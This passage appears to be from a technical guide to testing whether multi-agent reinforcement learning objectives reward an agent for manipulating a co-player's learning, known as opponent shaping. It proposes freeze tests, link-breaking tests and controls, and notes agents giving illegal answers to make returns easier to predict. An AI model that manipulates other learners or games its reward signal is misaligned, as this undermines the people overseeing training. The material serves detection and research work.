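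Changing the rewards may also make a long trial unnecessary. Suppose each player in the first table's prisoner's dilemma receives the average of both payoffs. Each then gets −1 if both cooperate, −1.5 if only one does and −2 if both defect, so a player gets half a point more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Two naive learners with E = 1 would learn to cooperate, with no incentive to shape each other. Hubinger's post gives a similar example in which players have a 50% chance of having their actions swapped, which averages the payoffs and makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even for myopic agents.

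This solution requires control over both players' rewards. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered giving only the shaper the sum of both payoffs and found that, at equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and the co-player defected. A designer who controls only one agent is better off raising its payoff for mutual cooperation, as in the cooperative prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners still defected after that change alone, so the agent's return would also need to include the effects of its co-player's learning. If the designer can't make such a change, and exploiting a cooperative co-player earns a higher payoff than cooperating with it, the results favour leaving those effects out of the return.

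## Testing whether the co-player's learning is inside the objective

A designer has to check the finished set-up to find out whether training rewards an agent for influencing its co-player, because the trial length in a configuration file isn't enough to show this. Checks that need no training are a sensible place to start, since they examine the objective directly, and an agent's behaviour is a less reliable guide to what its training rewarded.

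### List what crosses the update

The test involves finding the line of code that updates the co-player and listing everything from before the update that still has an effect after it. In the Shaper loop of Khan and colleagues, the co-player's parameters, the agent's parameters, the agent's hidden state and the running total of the agent's rewards all carry over. The co-player's hidden state doesn't, because the loop clears it before the next episode.

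Pseudocode can omit details of how a co-player learns. Khan and colleagues' co-player in the prisoner's dilemma uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of gradients, and its bonus for unpredictable play shrinks as it trains. Adam's averages and the bonus schedule probably also carry over from one update to the next.

| What crosses the update | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The co-player's parameters, optimiser averages or stored games | The agent's effect on the co-player lasts |
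| The agent's memory | The agent can react to what the co-player has learned |
| A running return, or a value estimate that includes later episodes | The agent gets credit for later rewards |
| A score used to copy or choose agents | Selection can favour agents whose influence paid off |

Training rewards influence over the co-player's updates only if the agent's effect on the co-player lasts and later rewards feed back into the agent's own update or its selection. Memory alone meets neither condition. This rule doesn't cover code that simulates the co-player's next update, as LOLA does, or co-players that learn within an episode, so the designer has to check for those two cases separately.

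Adding a bonus to recorded rewards can confirm this reading of the code. A researcher records a batch of trials and picks a choice that the agent sometimes makes in episode 1, such as cooperating in the first round. They add 10 points to the agent's reward in episode 2 of every trial where it made that choice. They then refit any value function to the altered rewards and recompute how much credit the code gives the choice relative to the alternative. If the credit rises, rewards from after the co-player's update are affecting how the agent learns from decisions it made before the update. If it doesn't, the agent's own update is probably myopic, but a rule that selects agents by their long-run scores could still reward influence.

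### Train at several trial lengths

The next check is to train the agent at several values of E, keeping the total number of episodes and updates the same. If each update to the agent uses 100 episodes, the designer could run 100 trials of 1 episode, 20 trials of 5, or 5 trials of 20.

The co-players still differ, because an agent in one-episode trials only plays against co-players that have just started learning. The comparison therefore needs a control agent that plays twenty-episode trials with the same memory and update schedule, but whose return at each step counts rewards only up to the end of the current episode. The control and the original twenty-episode agent differ only in how the code computes their returns. The ShapeLLM experiments did not include this control.

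Final scores alone can't distinguish influence from skill, so the designer should also measure how much reward the agent sacrifices early on. The long-trial agent and the control can each play one episode against identical fresh co-players. If the long-trial agent earns less than the control in that episode but more by the end of the trial, it has probably learned to give up early reward to influence its co-player's learning. If it earns more from the start, better play is the simpler explanation. If the control makes the same sacrifice, either its training includes rewards from later episodes or the behaviour increases its reward within the episode.

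Changing the co-player's learning rate makes this check more specific. In the worked example on trial length, doubling the size of the co-player's updates reduced the minimum trial length that rewards shaping from ten episodes to six. If the sacrifice comes from shaping, it should therefore appear in shorter trials when the co-player learns faster. There is no obvious reason for ordinary skill to follow that pattern.

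The lack of an early sacrifice doesn't rule out shaping, because an agent can sometimes influence its co-player without giving up reward. In the Coin Game, an agent gains a point for each coin it takes, even if its aim is to change what the co-player learns.

### Freeze the co-player partway

If the co-player stops learning, an agent gains nothing more by trying to influence that learning. Khan and colleagues stopped the co-player's updates after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, which had never happened in training. Shaper switched to defection, while The Good Shepherd kept playing its shaping policy.

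The average scores show the switch less clearly. With this game's payoffs, the reported averages of −0.8 for Shaper and −2.0 for its co-player imply that Shaper cooperated in about 40% of rounds and the co-player in about 80%. If Shaper had always defected against that co-player, the scores would have been −0.4 and −2.8. Either the averages include many rounds from before the switch, or Shaper didn't switch completely in every run.

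A designer who repeats this test should run each trial twice from the same starting point, once with the freeze and once without. If the agent starts defecting at the same episode in both runs, the freeze didn't cause the change. The agent may be defecting after a set number of episodes, or exploiting any co-player that has become cooperative enough. If it starts defecting only after the freeze, its earlier behaviour depended on the co-player's continued learning.

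An agent that doesn't switch when its co-player stops learning may still be a shaper. The shaper in The Good Shepherd, for example, has a fixed policy, so it could never pass the freeze test. An agent with memory might also fail because it has never met a co-player that stops learning. The test can therefore help identify a shaper that adapts, but it can't show that an agent isn't a shaper.

The reverse test is to freeze the agent. Lee and colleagues did this by replaying trials with DUOS's final policy, and found that this policy alone couldn't produce the learner's cooperation.

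### Break the link between the agent and the updates

A more direct test keeps the co-player learning but prevents the agent from affecting what it learns. This is a proposal, not an established test. In each episode, the co-player plays one set of games with the agent and another with a stand-in, and it learns only from the games with the stand-in. If σₑ is the record of those games, the co-player's next parameters are

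$$\phi_{e+1}=G(\phi_e,\sigma_e)\quad\text{instead of}\quad \phi_{e+1}=G(\phi_e,\tau_e).$$

The agent's return is still the sum of R(θ, φₑ) over the trial, so the agent still gains from playing well against a changing co-player. But θ no longer affects φₑ, so the agent can't increase its return by influencing the co-player's updates.

A frozen copy of the trained agent is a good stand-in because the co-player then learns as it did before. The designer retrains the original agent with the copy in place. If the agent had been giving up reward only to influence the co-player, it should stop, because the copy now gives up that reward and the agent still benefits from the influence. If the behaviour continues after enough retraining, it probably raises the agent's reward within the episode or gives it information it can use later. The test therefore separates shaping from information-gathering,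 which a long return also rewards.

The designer has to retrain the agent because its existing policy comes from training in which influencing the co-player still increased the agent's reward. The designer also needs a second retraining run that uses the same two sets of games but lets the co-player learn from its games with the agent. If the behaviour disappears in that run too, breaking the link didn't cause it to disappear.

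*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for another purpose, finding weaknesses in agents that are meant to cooperate. An adversary that only lowers its partner's score tends to sabotage the game, which teaches the partner nothing. The method therefore pairs the adversary with an extra partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns to do well with the manipulator, but the researchers measure its effect on the agent under test. The manipulator is a shaper, trained by following the effect of its play through the adversary's next learning step. The method separates the partner an agent learns with from the partner it meets in evaluation, but it deliberately keeps influence in the manipulator's objective.

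Lauffer and colleagues warn that an agent may play badly in evaluation just because the new partner is unfamiliar. To prevent this, they include some games with the evaluation partner in the agent's learning data, at a small weight. In a link-breaking test, this would restore some of the influence the test is meant to remove. Starting with a copy of the trained agent avoids the problem at first, but the retrained agent may drift from the copy, so the designer should keep comparing how the co-player does with each.

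### Rule out competence and visible clues

In the Coin Game, a competent agent can stop a beginner from learning just by reaching all the coins first. Khan and colleagues fixed this by putting each player at the centre of its own view of the board. Beginners could then learn to collect about as many coins as a competent opponent.

Their baseline, a fresh learner facing a frozen agent from a trained naive pair, shows how a beginner fares against a competent partner that isn't trying to shape it. The frozen agent knows the game, but its training never gave it credit for another agent's learning. These are the naive learner's average rewards per episode in the Coin Game:

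| The learner's partner | Standard test | After 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Another beginner, learning alongside it | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| A frozen, pre-trained naive agent | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Shaper | −3.35 | −4.84 |

The competent frozen agent seems to have held the fresh learner back only temporarily, whereas the learner facing Shaper did even worse with more time. The size of the temporary setback is uncertain, because the paper's table of medians gives 1.48 for that learner, which is too far from the mean of −0.30 for both figures to describe the same runs. Shaper's co-player does much worse by either measure.

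This baseline is too easy to beat in some games, because the frozen agent can't adapt. In the gridworld version of matching pennies, it lost 0.17 per episode to the fresh learner, which could learn to beat its fixed play. Any agent that reacted to its opponent's habits might do better without shaping its opponent. The control with full memory and single-episode returns is a stronger baseline, because it can play well and react to its opponent.

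The Coin Game also makes memory tests misleading, because the board can reveal a recent defection, as when both players and a coin share a square. Khan and colleagues put the chance of starting an episode in such a position at 0.12%, but that is roughly the chance of both players and both coins landing on the same square of the nine. The chance of both players sharing a square with at least one coin is about 2.3%, still low enough for the position to be a useful clue. Clearing an agent's memory therefore doesn't necessarily remove its knowledge of the past.

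Controls matter even when the co-player's behaviour changes in the expected direction. Lee and colleagues tested Reciprocator, a shaping method whose reward depends on the opponent's returns, by measuring how often a naive learner playing against it took coins of its own colour. All four runs exceeded their 52% threshold for a single run, averaging 61.7%. But one of two control runs without a Reciprocator also exceeded it, at 53.1%, so they called the check uninformative. A designer should run enough controls to learn how much results vary across runs with naive pairs before setting such a threshold.

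### A worked example of skill and influence

The numbers in this example are invented. In each episode, an agent earns 3 points for collecting coins plus 5q, where q is the probability that its co-player leaves the agent's coins alone. At first q is 0.2. The agent can give up 1.8 points to reward the co-player, which raises q by 0.08 for all later episodes, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise q stays the same.

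An agent with single-episode returns never pays this cost, so it earns 4 points per episode and 80 over 20 episodes. Suppose that an agent trained with E = 20 earns 120. It might have become better at collecting coins and earn 5 points from them instead of 3. Or it might be no better at collecting coins, but reward its co-player for the first ten episodes and enjoy the benefits in the last ten. The total score is the same in both cases, but other measurements differ:

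| Measurement | Single-episode returns | E = 20, more skill | E = 20, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in episode 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Average in episodes 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Average in episodes 16 to 20 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Total over 20 episodes | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Reward in episode 1 after breaking the link and retraining | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Total after breaking the link and retraining | 80 | 120 | 138 |

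The last two rows use a frozen copy of each agent as the stand-in. The shaper's copy keeps rewarding the co-player, so the retrained shaper can stop making that sacrifice and still benefit as q rises. The skilled agent has no such sacrifice to avoid, so its score doesn't change.

An agent could also be both skilled and a shaper. It would earn 5 + 1 − 1.8 = 4.2 points in episode 1, slightly more than the agent with single-episode returns, so comparing their early scores would not reveal that it was giving up reward to influence its co-player. After the designer broke the link and retrained it, its reward in episode 1 would rise to 6.0. The increase of 1.8 is the reward it had been giving up.

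### When no shaping appears

Not finding shaping is weak evidence that the objective doesn't reward it, because training can fail to produce behavior that the objective rewards, as it did with large batches. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests very simple to make this failure less likely.

ShapeLLM nearly produced a misleading null result. Its value function had to predict returns ranging from a single round's reward to a whole trial's total. With the default settings, the value function's early errors outweighed the part of the training signal that improves play. Some agents learned to give illegal answers, apparently because this made their returns easier to predict. Garcia Segura and colleagues reduced the weight on these errors from 0.2 to 0.003 or less, depending on the experiment. A team that kept the default might have concluded that five-episode trials don't produce shaping.

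Even methods designed for shaping don't find it reliably. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce two of them in the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with its paper's settings and in none of three with its released code. Their version of Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. If a method finds shaping in one run out of three, a test of three runs will miss it about 30% of the time. It takes eight runs to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

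To avoid relying on training, a designer can write a shaping policy by hand and score it with the set-up's own objective. If this policy scores higher than the trained agent, the objective rewards shaping and training failed to find it. A lower score doesn't rule out that the objective rewards shaping, because a better shaping policy might exist.

It also helps to check that the training method can find shaping when the agent has a strong incentive to shape. The designer can keep the same network, optimiser and amount of experience, but use a long trial and a co-player that learns quickly. If the agent learns to shape in that setting but not with single-episode returns, the negative result is much better evidence that the shorter return removed the incentive. If the agent doesn't learn to shape in either setting, the designer has learned only that the training method is too weak for the test.
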